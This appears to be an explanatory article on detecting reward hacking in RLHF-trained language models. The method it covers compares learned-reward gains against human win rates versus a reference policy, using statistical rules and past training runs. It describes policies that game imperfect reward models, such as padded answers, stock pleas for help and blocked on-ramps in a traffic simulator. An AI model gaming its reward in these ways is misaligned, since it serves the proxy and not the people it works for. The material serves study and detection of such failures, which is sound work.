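# Detecting reward hacking by comparing reward-model gains with human preference against a reference policy

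## Reward models, reference policies and the disagreement to be detected

In machine learning, reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high score on the measure used to train it while doing badly at the task the measure stands for. Language models are prone to it under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a scoring model to people's choices between answers and then adjust the language model until its answers score well. The scoring model only approximates those people's judgement, so a rising score can mean better answers or answers that exploit the approximation. One way to tell which is to show people answers from the trained model beside answers from the model that training started from, and ask which they prefer. If the score has risen but people prefer the starting model's answers, the score has stopped tracking quality.

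This check has no standard name, and researchers have not agreed on how large the disagreement must be to count as reward hacking. Versions of the rule are scattered across training reports, definitions of reward hacking and recent diagnostic papers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' manual, states it perhaps most bluntly. Its debugging checklist tells engineers to measure how often the trained model beats the starting model on prompts kept out of training. If that rate is flat or falling while the reward score rises, the manual treats reward hacking as confirmed.

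### From human comparisons to a trained policy

The pipeline took its familiar form at OpenAI. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to train models that summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to general instructions and produced InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT.

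The InstructGPT team started from GPT-3, a model trained to continue text from the internet. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The result is the supervised model.

For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked four to nine answers, most of them from supervised models. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The team trained a reward model on these pairs. A reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced so that it returns a single number, the learned reward, for a prompt and an answer.

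In the last step, the supervised model answered a third set of about 31,000 prompts, which had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), shifted the supervised model towards higher-scoring answers. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement-learning term for a rule that gives each prompt a distribution over possible answers. A frozen copy of the supervised model usually serves as the reference policy.

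Developers have since varied where the score comes from. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three sources now in use: human comparisons, comparisons by another AI model, and programmatic checks such as unit tests. Some methods drop the separate reward model. For example, the method introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, though it keeps a reference policy.

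### What a score means

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for paired contests. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the contractors' recorded choices, by minimising the average of −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected one).

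The formula uses only differences between rewards, so learned rewards have no natural zero. Adding five points to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues make the stronger claim that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. So if a poem scores 4 and an answer to a tax question scores 1, the scores do not show that the poem is the better answer. Teams set the zero by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with human-written summaries.

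The reward gain is the policy's mean learned reward minus the reference policy's mean on the same prompts. It is meaningful because the subtraction cancels the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards. The Bradley–Terry formula converts differences in score into a predicted win rate, the share of comparisons that the policy would win if the reward model were right. Because the formula is not linear, it has to be applied to each pair before averaging. If the policy leads by one point on every prompt, the predicted win rate is 73 per cent. If it leads by four points on half the prompts and trails by two on the other half, the mean gain is still one point, but the predicted win rate is only 55 per cent.

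The method compares the reward-model gain with the human win rate, which is the share of paired comparisons in which people choose the policy's answer over the reference policy's, counting each tie as half a win.

### The KL penalty

PPO on its own would push the policy towards any text that scores well, including kinds of text that no contractor ever judged. Both OpenAI teams therefore subtracted a penalty from the learned reward:

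R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ].

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is twenty times as likely as the reference to give an answer, the logarithm of that ratio is about 3 and the answer loses 3β points. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that the reference policy would rarely give.

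Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from repeating a few stock answers, and it keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

The penalty does not correct errors in the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best possible policy under this objective multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales. With β at 0.5, if one answer scores two points higher than another, its relative probability rises by a factor of e^4, or about 55, whether the two points reflect real quality or an error in the reward model. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, which doesn't indicate whether its answers have improved.

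### Three jobs for the reference policy

The reference policy is the anchor in the penalty. It can also be the model whose answers people compare with the policy's during evaluation, and it can set the level of quality below which a policy counts as worse than no further training. These roles are easy to confuse because the supervised model often fills all three, but published experiments have used different models for different roles.

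In the summarisation work, the anchor was the supervised model and the opponent was a set of human-written summaries. People preferred the output of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written summaries 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times that size. The policy looks better than the supervised model, but only through comparison with a common opponent. Ouyang and colleagues compared all their models, down to 1.3 billion parameters, with the supervised model with 175 billion, which they chose because its performance fell near the middle of the range. A small policy could lose to that opponent and still have improved on the small model it was trained from, so a human win rate below half shows a decline only if the opponent is also the threshold.

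*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues for using the reference policy as the threshold. If training against an imperfect reward leaves true quality below that of the starting policy, the designer might have done better to keep the starting policy. This is a modest standard. From here on, "reward hacking" means only a rise in learned reward that comes with true quality below the reference policy's. "Over-optimisation" is the broader term for training past the point where more learned reward stops bringing more true quality, and an over-optimised policy may still be better than its reference.

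### The four outcomes

Take one fixed model as both opponent and threshold, and the comparison can come out in four ways.

| | People prefer the policy's answers | People prefer the reference policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned reward up** | Training worked, and the reward model tracked the improvement | Suspected reward hacking |
| **Learned reward down** | The policy improved in a way that the reward model scores as a loss | Training failed, and the reward model registered the failure |

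In a hypothetical hacking case, a user wants a dinner in twenty minutes and mentions that the oven is broken. The reference policy suggests a stew of fried garlic and cumin, tinned chickpeas and spinach, simmered for ten minutes. The trained policy suggests a "foolproof" chickpea gratin that bakes for 35 minutes at 200 degrees, with a formatted ingredient list and four chef's tips. Suppose the reward model gives the stew 0.8 and the gratin 2.3. The difference of 1.5 points implies an 82 per cent chance that a person prefers the gratin, but a user without an oven will choose the stew.

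The scores are invented, but real reward models have shown the same weakness. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether their larger reward model scored the improved version higher. When the edits shortened the summary, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6 per cent of the time, while human judges chose it 76.4 per cent of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists "length hacking", in which verbose answers earn more reward than concise correct ones, among the common failures of RLHF.

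A single pair like the gratin and the stew proves nothing, since with a predicted win rate of 82 per cent, people would be expected to choose the other answer nearly one time in five. But if the predicted win rate over several hundred prompts is 82 per cent and people choose the policy's answer in only 40 per cent of them, chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

The two cells on the right of the table call for different repairs, which is a good reason not to look at human preference alone. The robotics paper *SOLE-R1* (2026) makes the same distinction. Its robots learn from a reward that a model computes by estimating progress from video. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 supplied the reward, failed runs mostly combined high estimated success with low true success, which the paper classes as reward hacking. With the paper's own reward model, estimated and true success were more often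 both low, because the reward was too flat or too noisy to learn from. A developer with that problem needs a stronger reward, while optimizing harder against a hacked reward would make the hacking worse.

Real results can also fall on the borders between cells. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained to answer questions about charts and rewarded only for correct formatting. Its reward rose 4.7-fold and its accuracy 1.1-fold. Most of the reward gain did not reflect better answers, but accuracy did not fall, so the run is not reward hacking in the narrow sense. A policy whose win rate stays at 65 per cent while its reward climbs is also a borderline case, because it shows over-optimisation under the manual's rule about a flat win rate, but people still prefer it to the reference. Sources also differ on how far a figure must move before it counts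 as up or down.

### Why the learned reward needs an outside check

During training, the learned reward is both the target and the main measure of progress, so a reward-model error that raises the scores of bad answers also raises the curve that engineers watch. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes training in which the loss falls normally and the reward curves look healthy, but the human evaluation that would reveal the decline in answer quality does not run alongside training. The paper asserts this pattern without measuring how common it is. However common it is, the reward curve alone cannot distinguish between the top two cells of the table.

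Testing the reward model in advance is of limited help. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they had not seen 69.6 per cent of the time, close to the rate of about 73 per cent at which contractors agreed with one another. But most of the team's comparisons involved answers from supervised models. Optimisation then moves the policy towards other kinds of answers, for which the reward model may not be as accurate.

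Having people score every answer would take too much time and money. Wang and colleagues say that proxies are used because human preferences are expensive, noisy and hard to observe. The comparisons for the summarisation project, about 65,000 in the released dataset, took thousands of hours of contractors' time. At an assumed one minute per judgement, a single pass through InstructGPT's 31,000 reinforcement-learning prompts would take more than 500 hours. The judgements would also go out of date, because each update changes the policy, which may then no longer give the answers that people judged. A team can instead save a copy of the policy now and then (a checkpoint) and have people judge a sample of its answers.

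## How the flag is defined and where its thresholds are set

After collecting learned rewards and human judgements for a checkpoint, a team must decide what result would count as reward hacking. Formal definitions specify which quantities to compare, but they assume the true reward is known. In practice, a team can only estimate quality from a sample of prompts, so it also needs thresholds that allow for sampling error.

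### Two definitions of hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when training on an imperfect reward could make a policy worse. Write J_proxy(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns under the proxy, and J_true(π) for its average under the true reward. For a language model, J_proxy is the mean learned reward. The proxy is hackable if the set of available policies contains two, π and π′, such that

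J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and a policy with a higher proxy reward never has a lower true reward.

In their example, a robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. The robot may skip the kitchen, but no choice that scores higher on the proxy is worse for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

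Outside such small cases, unhackable proxies almost never exist. Suppose that a proxy is unhackable and that neither reward is constant. Consider mixtures that follow a policy that is best under both rewards with probability λ, and otherwise follow one that is worst under both. As λ increases from 0 to 1, both rewards rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum. Any other policy π therefore matches one mixture on proxy reward and one on true reward. These must be the same mixture, because otherwise a mixture between them would score higher than π on one reward and lower on the other, which would make the proxy hackable. The proxy and the true reward therefore rank all policies identically.

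This argument requires policies that can pick a strategy at random and then stick to it. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that choose afresh in every state, and for the subset of those whose proxy reward is within any fixed margin of the best. Considering only well-trained policies therefore doesn't avoid the problem. If the set of policies is finite, such as a set of saved checkpoints, there is always some unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of the true ranking, but a particular reward model may not be such a proxy.

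Practically every learned reward would count as hackable before training began, so hackability is useless as a flag. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. They suggest relaxing it by ignoring reversed pairs whose true rewards differ by at most a small amount ε, which is the idea behind a tolerance.

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a definition closer to what people mean by reward hacking. It had to exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies. For example, training a policy on the negative of the true reward would lower quality, but nobody would say that the policy had hacked a proxy. The definition also had to state how low the true reward must go, because a mediocre policy has not necessarily hacked anything.

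They meet both requirements with a base policy, which plays the part of the reference policy. Let p and t be the proxy and true rewards of an answer drawn from the base policy, with means p̄ and t̄ and standard deviations σ_p and σ_t. Their Definition 4.1 requires the two rewards to correlate on those answers:

E[ ((p − p̄) / σ_p) · ((t − t̄) / σ_t) ] = ρ, with ρ > 0.

Under Definition 4.2, reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for such a proxy has

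J_true(π) < J_true(π_ref).

The argument for the first definition is that designers usually choose a proxy that makes sense over some familiar range of behaviour. In one of the simulators that Laidlaw and colleagues used, the true reward penalises total commuting time and the proxy is average speed. When cars behave as human drivers do, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. A policy trained on speed alone had autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 to about −57,000.

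The definition uses a base policy to establish that the proxy was reasonable. The same policy can also supply the threshold, because it is the fallback the designer already has.

For a language model, Definition 4.1 suggests checking, before the main comparison, whether the reward model predicts people's choices between the reference policy's own answers better than chance. If it doesn't, a low human win rate shows that the reward model was bad from the start, not that optimisation broke it. InstructGPT's reward models would pass this check, since they predicted nearly 70 per cent of choices among answers that came mostly from supervised models.

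### Could a formula replace the human judgements?

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound that could in principle clear a policy without asking anyone which answers they prefer:

( J_true(π) − J_true(π_ref) ) / σ_t ≥ (1/ρ) · [ ( J_proxy(π) − J_proxy(π_ref) ) / σ_p − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which for a language model is the average of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own answers, minus one. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward has risen. Under this bound, the further the policy has moved from the reference, the larger the reward gain must be before it counts as evidence of improvement.

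The condition is very hard for language models to meet. The chi-squared divergence is always at least e^KL − 1, so it is at least 19 when the KL divergence is 3. If the correlation is 0.5, the reward gain then has to exceed 3.8 standard deviations of the reference policy's scores. At a KL divergence of 10, it has to exceed nearly 130 standard deviations. A policy that far from the reference will almost certainly fail the condition whether or not it has improved, so someone has to look at its answers to find out.

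### Objections to the reference policy as threshold

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) restates the Laidlaw definition in a form close to a detector, in which the policy scores higher than the reference on the proxy but lower on the true reward. The paper objects that the reference is a free parameter, and that a policy can fall below a very good reference and still do no harm. It adds that a single baseline doesn't measure severity, so a policy just below the reference gets the same label as one far below it.

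Both points are correct, and the first matters in practice. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reuses the reference-policy set-up, and in one environment its reference takes 10 per cent of its actions at random so that training has room to improve on it. That is reasonable in an experiment on training methods, but it makes the reference easier to beat for every policy tested.

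*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead defines hacking without a reference policy. Under its definition, hacking exists if the proxy reward far exceeds the true reward for at least one situation and action. This doesn't work for a reward model trained on comparisons. Its scores have no natural zero, so adding a large constant to all of them would make every answer count as hacking. The definition would also report hacking even if the reward model overrated only an answer that the policy never gives. Comparison with a reference policy avoids both problems, but the result then depends on the reference.

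### From definition to measurement

To apply the definition, a team has the policy and the reference policy answer the same prompts, which neither model saw in training, under the same sampling settings. The reward model scores both answers. The team should use the learned reward alone, without the KL penalty, because the penalty lowers the policy's score for moving away from the reference even when its answers have improved.

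For each prompt, let d be the policy's score minus the reference policy's score. The reward gain is the mean of d over the n prompts, and its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √n. Subtracting within each prompt usually shrinks the standard error, because some prompts get higher scores than others regardless of which policy responds.

People then judge the same pairs without knowing which model wrote which answer. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a study of reward models that favour long answers, showed human raters the two answers in random positions and let them call the answers similar. The study also used GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4's ratings depend partly on which answer comes first, so the study ran each comparison in both orders and counted an answer as the winner only if it won both times, or won once and tied once.

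In that study, each pair received at least three human ratings, and each comparison used 60 prompts. Rating a pair three times makes the verdict on it more reliable but doesn't provide evidence about three prompts. A team that collects ratings this way should average them within each prompt before computing a standard error.

The human win rate is

w = (wins + ½ · ties) / n.

If each win counts as 1, each tie as ½ and each loss as 0, an approximate 95 per cent interval for the win rate w is w ± 1.96s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the n scores. With no ties, s = √(w(1 − w)).

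The treatment of ties can change the win rate substantially. Suppose a policy has 100 wins, 160 ties and 140 losses in 400 comparisons. Its win rate is 45 per cent if ties count as half a win, 42 per cent if ties are dropped, and 25 per cent if only outright wins count. Counting only outright wins is dangerous with a 50 per cent threshold, because a policy that wins more often than it loses can still fall below the threshold if there are enough ties.

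*ODIN* reports a different figure, the win score:

win score = 50 + 100 · (wins − losses) / n.

In the example, the win score is 40. A win score of 50 equals a win rate of 50 per cent, but the win score changes by two points for each point of win rate, so it can range from −50 to 150. A tolerance of five points on the win score is therefore only two and a half points on the win rate. Readers comparing thresholds across papers need to check which measure each paper uses.

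Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, also code a tie as one half. They compare an optimised policy with a reference policy to correct a hand-written reward, and they sort the pairs by whether the reward agrees with the preference. A tie counts as agreement only if the reward also gives both sides the same total. Real-valued totals would hardly ever be equal, so a pair-by-pair count would nearly always record a tie as a disagreement, whereas a win rate treats it as neutral. Their simulated judges never return ties, so the issue didn't arise in their experiments.

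### Mean reward and win rate are different averages

Although the definition compares mean true rewards and people supply only preferences, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give a reason to use win rates in *Preference learning made easy*. They require an evaluation based only on comparison data to rise with the probability that people prefer the model's answer, and to weight prompts and answers by how often they occur. They prove that only a win rate against a fixed opponent meets both conditions, though one may first apply any increasing function to each preference probability.

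If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, mean reward is a member of this family, with the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), as its function. The reward gain then averages log-odds, while the ordinary win rate averages probabilities, so the two can point in opposite directions even if the reward model is perfect.

Suppose the reward model is perfect, and the policy scores four points above the reference on 30 per cent of prompts and one point below it on the rest. The mean reward gain is +0.5, but people prefer the policy only 48 per cent of the time. With enough data, a detector that looks for a positive gain and a win rate below half would flag this policy, although its mean true reward has risen. The detector can also miss hacking. If the policy instead scores four points below the reference on 30 per cent of prompts and one point above it on the rest, it wins 52 per cent of comparisons while its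 mean true reward falls by half a point. This is hacking under Definition 4.2 if an imperfect proxy has meanwhile risen, but the detector would not flag it because the win rate is above half.

A team can avoid the first error by replacing the reward gain with the predicted win rate, computed pair by pair. In the first case, the predicted win rate is also 48 per cent, so there is no disagreement to flag. The second case has no statistical fix, because a win rate measures how often people prefer an answer, not how strongly. A team that worries about rare, very bad answers has to look for them separately.

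### Sign, tolerance and gap

The simplest detector is a sign rule, which flags a policy if its reward gain is above zero and its human win rate is below 50 per cent. Applied to the raw figures, this rule flags policies far too readily. A policy exactly as good as its reference would have a win rate below half in 48 per cent of samples of 400 judgements. A usable version requires the whole interval for the reward gain to lie above zero and the whole interval for the win rate to lie below 50 per cent.

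This version flags a policy only if one statistical test shows that its reward has risen and another shows that people prefer the reference. Neither test needs a stricter threshold to correct for multiple testing. That correction is needed when either test alone can trigger the flag, because each then adds its own chance of error. If a policy is not hacking, either its reward has not really risen or people do not really prefer the reference. In the second case, a false alarm requires the human test to err in one particular direction, which a 95 per cent interval allows at most about 2.5 per cent of the time. Requiring the reward test to succeed as well can only make false alarms rarer. The same reasoning applies if the reward has not risen.

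Requiring both tests to succeed means missing more hacking. If each test would detect its own effect 80 per cent of the time, both might succeed together only 60 per cent of the time. In practice the reward test seldom causes the miss, because reward scores are easy to collect and the policy was trained to raise them. False alarms become more likely with repeated testing, and a team that applies the rule to ten checkpoints can have up to a 25 per cent chance of at least one.

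A second rule adds a tolerance. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) gives an explicit version for scores from model judges. A change counts as a rise only if it exceeds ε and as a fall only if it is below −ε, and reward hacking means that the learned reward rises while the main judge's score falls. The default ε is 10⁻⁸, which is meant to absorb rounding error. When judges rate answers from 1 to 10, practically any change counts. Abahana also compares successive checkpoints rather than comparing each checkpoint with a fixed reference. A policy can therefore be flagged when it gets slightly worse than its own best but is still better than the model it started from, which is over-optimisation rather than hacking in the narrow sense.

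A tolerance large enough to matter needs a unit that means the same in every project. Percentage points work for human preference, but each reward model has its own scale, so the reward tolerance should be stated in standard deviations of the reference policy's scores or as a predicted win rate.

The third rule asks whether people prefer the policy as often as the reward model predicts. It subtracts the human win rate from the predicted win rate:

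gap = mean of σ(d) − w.

Stiennon and colleagues made this comparison when testing how hard they could optimise against an early version of their reward model. They trained policies under increasing optimisation pressure and had people compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, human preference fell behind the reward model's prediction and eventually moved in the opposite direction. In a run like this, a gap appears before the win rate drops below half, so the gap rule can give an earlier warning than the sign rule.

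### An example with 400 prompts

In an example with 400 prompts, one judgement per prompt and no ties, the policy's average reward gain over the reference is 1.0 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points across prompts. The standard error of the gain is 0.015, so the learned reward has clearly risen. The predicted win rate is about 73 per cent.

Suppose people prefer the policy's answer in 172 of 400 cases. The win rate is 43 per cent, with an interval from about 38 to 48 per cent. The whole interval is below 50 per cent, so the sign rule flags the policy. If the two policies were equally good, a result this low would occur about three times in a thousand.

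With a tolerance of five points, the rule requires the whole interval to lie below 45 per cent. The upper end is near 48, so there is no flag. If a team instead applies the tolerance to the estimate itself, the flag returns, because 43 is below 45. A description of the rule is therefore incomplete if it gives only "a five-point tolerance" and not whether the tolerance applies to the interval or the estimate.

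Now suppose people prefer the policy in 220 cases, or 55 per cent. The interval runs from just over 50 to about 60 per cent, so the policy passes the sign rule with or without the tolerance. But the reward model predicted about 292 wins, or 73 per cent. Chance cannot plausibly explain a shortfall of 18 points, give or take about five.

| Rule | 172 wins (43%) | 220 wins (55%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign rule, using intervals** | Flag | No flag |
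| **Sign rule with a five-point tolerance on the interval** | No flag | No flag |
| **Gap between predicted and observed win rate** | 30-point shortfall | 18-point shortfall |

The policy with 220 wins is not reward hacking under Definition 4.2, since people prefer it to the reference. Its shortfall shows that the learned reward overstates the improvement. Discarding the policy would lose a real gain, so a sensible response would be to check more answers before training further, or to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model.

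### What the gap rule assumes

The 73 per cent prediction depends on the lead being nearly the same on every prompt. If the mean gain is still 1.0 but the leads are normally distributed with a standard deviation of two points, the predicted win rate is 65 per cent, and the shortfall at 220 wins is 10 points instead of 18. In the earlier case of four-point leads and two-point deficits, the prediction of 55 per cent would have been correct, and a team that applied the logistic function to the mean gain would have flagged a false shortfall of 18 points.

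The rule also needs a calibrated reward model, one whose predicted probabilities match how often people choose each answer. Among pairs where it gives one answer a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, people should choose that answer about 73 per cent of the time. A reward model can rank answers well and still be overconfident. Doubling every score, for example, changes neither the rankings nor the sign rule's result, but it turns a 73 per cent prediction into 88 per cent.

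Dividing all scores by a constant, called a temperature, can correct overconfidence. The temperature is chosen to fit held-out human choices. Abahana reports a calibrated temperature of 1.554 for the reward model in that study. In the example, the same temperature would lower the prediction for a one-point lead from 73 per cent to 66, and the shortfall at 220 wins would shrink to about 11 points. A team that hadn't calibrated would blame optimisation for an error that was present before training.

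A single temperature may not be enough. Zhang and Ranganath point out that the Bradley–Terry formula makes strong assumptions. If people prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time and B to C 70 per cent of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C about 78 per cent of the time. Real preferences may not fit this pattern, and when they don't, no set of scores will predict all the win rates correctly.

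Careless judging also produces a gap. If one judgement in five is a coin toss, a true win rate of 73 per cent shows up as about 68 per cent. Such random error pulls the expected win rate towards 50 per cent but not past it, so it can create a false shortfall under the gap rule, while it only weakens the sign rule. For these reasons, a gap is most informative when a team has already measured the reward model's calibration on the reference policy's answers, using the same judges, and looks at how much worse the predictions have become.

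Some rewards work with the sign rule but not the gap rule. A programmatic check such as a unit test gives only a pass or a fail, and a ten-point rise in the pass rate doesn't imply any particular human win rate.

### Missed hacking and false alarms

With 400 judgements and no ties, the sign rule with intervals flags a policy that wins 180 or fewer, and a five-point tolerance lowers that threshold to 160. A policy with a true win rate of 45 per cent, meaning the share it would win if everyone judged every prompt, is worse than its reference. The rule flags it in about half of all samples without the tolerance and in about one in forty with it. If the true win rate is 40 per cent, the rule flags the policy in 98 per cent of samples without the tolerance and in about half with it.

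The tolerance is worth having despite that drawback if small losses don't matter, or if a quirk of the judging could shift the result by a few points. It only partly provides the scale of severity that Marklund and colleagues find missing, because a policy that narrowly loses 60 per cent of comparisons has the same win rate as one that loses them disastrously.

The gap rule requires choosing how large a shortfall to accept. A limit of five points would give early warning but also flag many reward models that are merely overconfident. A limit of 20 points would not flag the policy with 220 wins in the example. A lower limit makes sense if responding to an alarm takes little work, such as reading fifty more answers, and a higher one makes sense if it means stopping a training run.

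Under all of these rules, a policy is presumed sound until the evidence shows otherwise. A team deciding whether to release a model may instead accept a policy only if the whole interval for its win rate lies above 50 per cent. In the example, that requires at least 220 wins. A policy with 181 to 219 wins is neither flagged nor cleared, and only more judgements will shrink that range.

None of these thresholds is standard. Laidlaw and colleagues could use a strict inequality with no margin because they had the true reward in their experiments. Stiennon and colleagues presented the gap as a curve rather than a pass-or-fail test. The practitioners' manual that treats a flat or falling win rate as proof gives no margin of error. Since a five-point tolerance reverses the verdict at 172 wins, a team should choose its rule before it sees the judgements.

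## Training runs checked by human comparisons

Applying any of these rules requires a training run with records of both the learned reward and people's choices. Stiennon and colleagues recorded both in 2020 for models that summarise Reddit posts, and a team at Anthropic did so in 2022 for a chat assistant. These models are several generations old, and their figures can't be used to predict how soon a current policy would go wrong. The studies are still useful because people judged policies at several stages of optimisation. A 2026 paper uses human labels differently, in an alarm meant to go off before people notice a decline.

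### Summaries under increasing optimisation

In the experiment that illustrated the gap rule, Stiennon and colleagues optimised policies against an early reward model with 1.3 billion parameters. They increased the optimisation pressure by weakening the KL penalty, until people's preferences moved in the opposite direction to the reward model's predictions.

Three policies trained against this reward model with the penalty coefficient β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 reached KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19, respectively. Another reached 250.

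The paper includes samples from the policy at 250. The policy's summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Nearly every sample includes the phrase "negatively effecting", and most end with a plea such as "pls halp". The summaries still convey roughly what each post was about, but a reader can see that something has gone wrong without 400 comparisons.

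The pleas for help may come from an error in the reward model. In a separate test of the final reward models, the team added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't usually ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the original summary higher only 34.3 per cent of the time. A policy trained against a reward model with this error earns reward by asking for advice whether or not the post did.

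The training data also help explain the failure. The paper lists about 47,000 comparisons used to train the early reward model. Only about 2,600 of them included summaries from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and that policy had a KL divergence of 1.8. At a KL divergence of 250, the reward model was scoring text very different from the summaries in its training comparisons.

For the next version of the reward model, the team added about 17,600 comparisons, roughly 12,000 of which included summaries from the three policies with KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19. The final small policy, trained against that version, had a KL divergence of 18 and achieved the 61 per cent win rate mentioned earlier. The team had also cleaned the data and improved the training settings by then, so the result can't be attributed to the new comparisons alone.

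### Reading the summarisation result

Because the comparison was against human-written summaries, a policy that wins less than half the time isn't necessarily reward hacking. The relevant threshold is the supervised model's win rate against the same summaries. Using this threshold assumes that the model with the higher win rate against those summaries would also win a direct comparison, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

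KL divergence turned out to be a poor measure of how much optimisation the reward model could take. The team also tried a method without reinforcement learning, called best-of-N sampling. The supervised model writes N summaries and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The KL divergence of the resulting policy is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

which is about 3.2 for N = 64. At the same average reward, people judged best-of-N and PPO policies to be of similar quality, although the PPO policies had moved further from the supervised model. A KL limit that works for one method may therefore be wrong for another. Best-of-N also gives a team a way to test a reward model before training a policy against it, since people can judge the selected answers at increasing N.

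Two of the team's controls would be useful in any study of this kind. The first tested whether the judges' standards had drifted over the project, which would look like a change in the policy. Most batches included comparisons between the supervised model and the human-written summaries. Neither was being trained, so a change in that win rate would have pointed to the judges. The win rate stayed constant within noise.

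The team also controlled for length, because the trained policies wrote longer summaries, which people tend to prefer under a tight length limit. They fitted a logistic regression that predicted each choice from the identity of the two policies and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate win rates at equal lengths. This lowered the policies' win rates by about five percentage points, although the larger policy still won about 65 per cent of comparisons. A shift of that size could change the conclusion about a policy whose win rate is near a threshold.

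### Crowdworkers against the starting model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's work on a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked with the models, saw two replies at each turn and chose the better one. The team trained reward models, which it calls preference models, on those choices.

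They report human preference as Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a given difference always implies the same win rate. If Δ is the policy's rating minus its opponent's, then

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

The Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry formula with 10 in place of e and a different unit, so one point of learned reward equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. A policy that leads another by two points of learned reward should lead by about 350 Elo points and win 88 per cent of comparisons. The conversion puts learned reward and human preference on the same scale, which makes a gap between them easy to see.

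The conversion is accurate only if the reward model is well calibrated. On held-out comparisons, reward models trained on helpfulness data alone were very well calibrated. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident: people chose the higher-scoring reply a little more often than predicted. Accuracy fell when both replies had high scores, which is a problem for reinforcement learning because training moves the policy towards high scores.

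Bai and colleagues say that a rigorous way to test a reward model is to have crowdworkers compare saved copies of the policy, including the initial one. They ran this test for helpfulness on two training runs. In both, they measured Elo ratings relative to the model that training started from, whose rating is also the right threshold for reward hacking.

Crowdworkers' ratings of the policies rose considerably during training but did not match the reward model's predictions. The sign rule would not flag these policies, because people preferred them to the starting model. The gap rule is meant to catch this kind of mismatch. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of it to distributional shift, meaning that the policies had come to write replies unlike those in the reward model's training data.

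Careless judging is a less convincing explanation. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63 per cent of the time, whereas contractors agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time on a subset of the summarisation data. But the reward model was trained on comparisons from the same pool of crowdworkers, so its predicted probabilities already reflect much of their inconsistency. The pool changed during the project, which weakens this argument.

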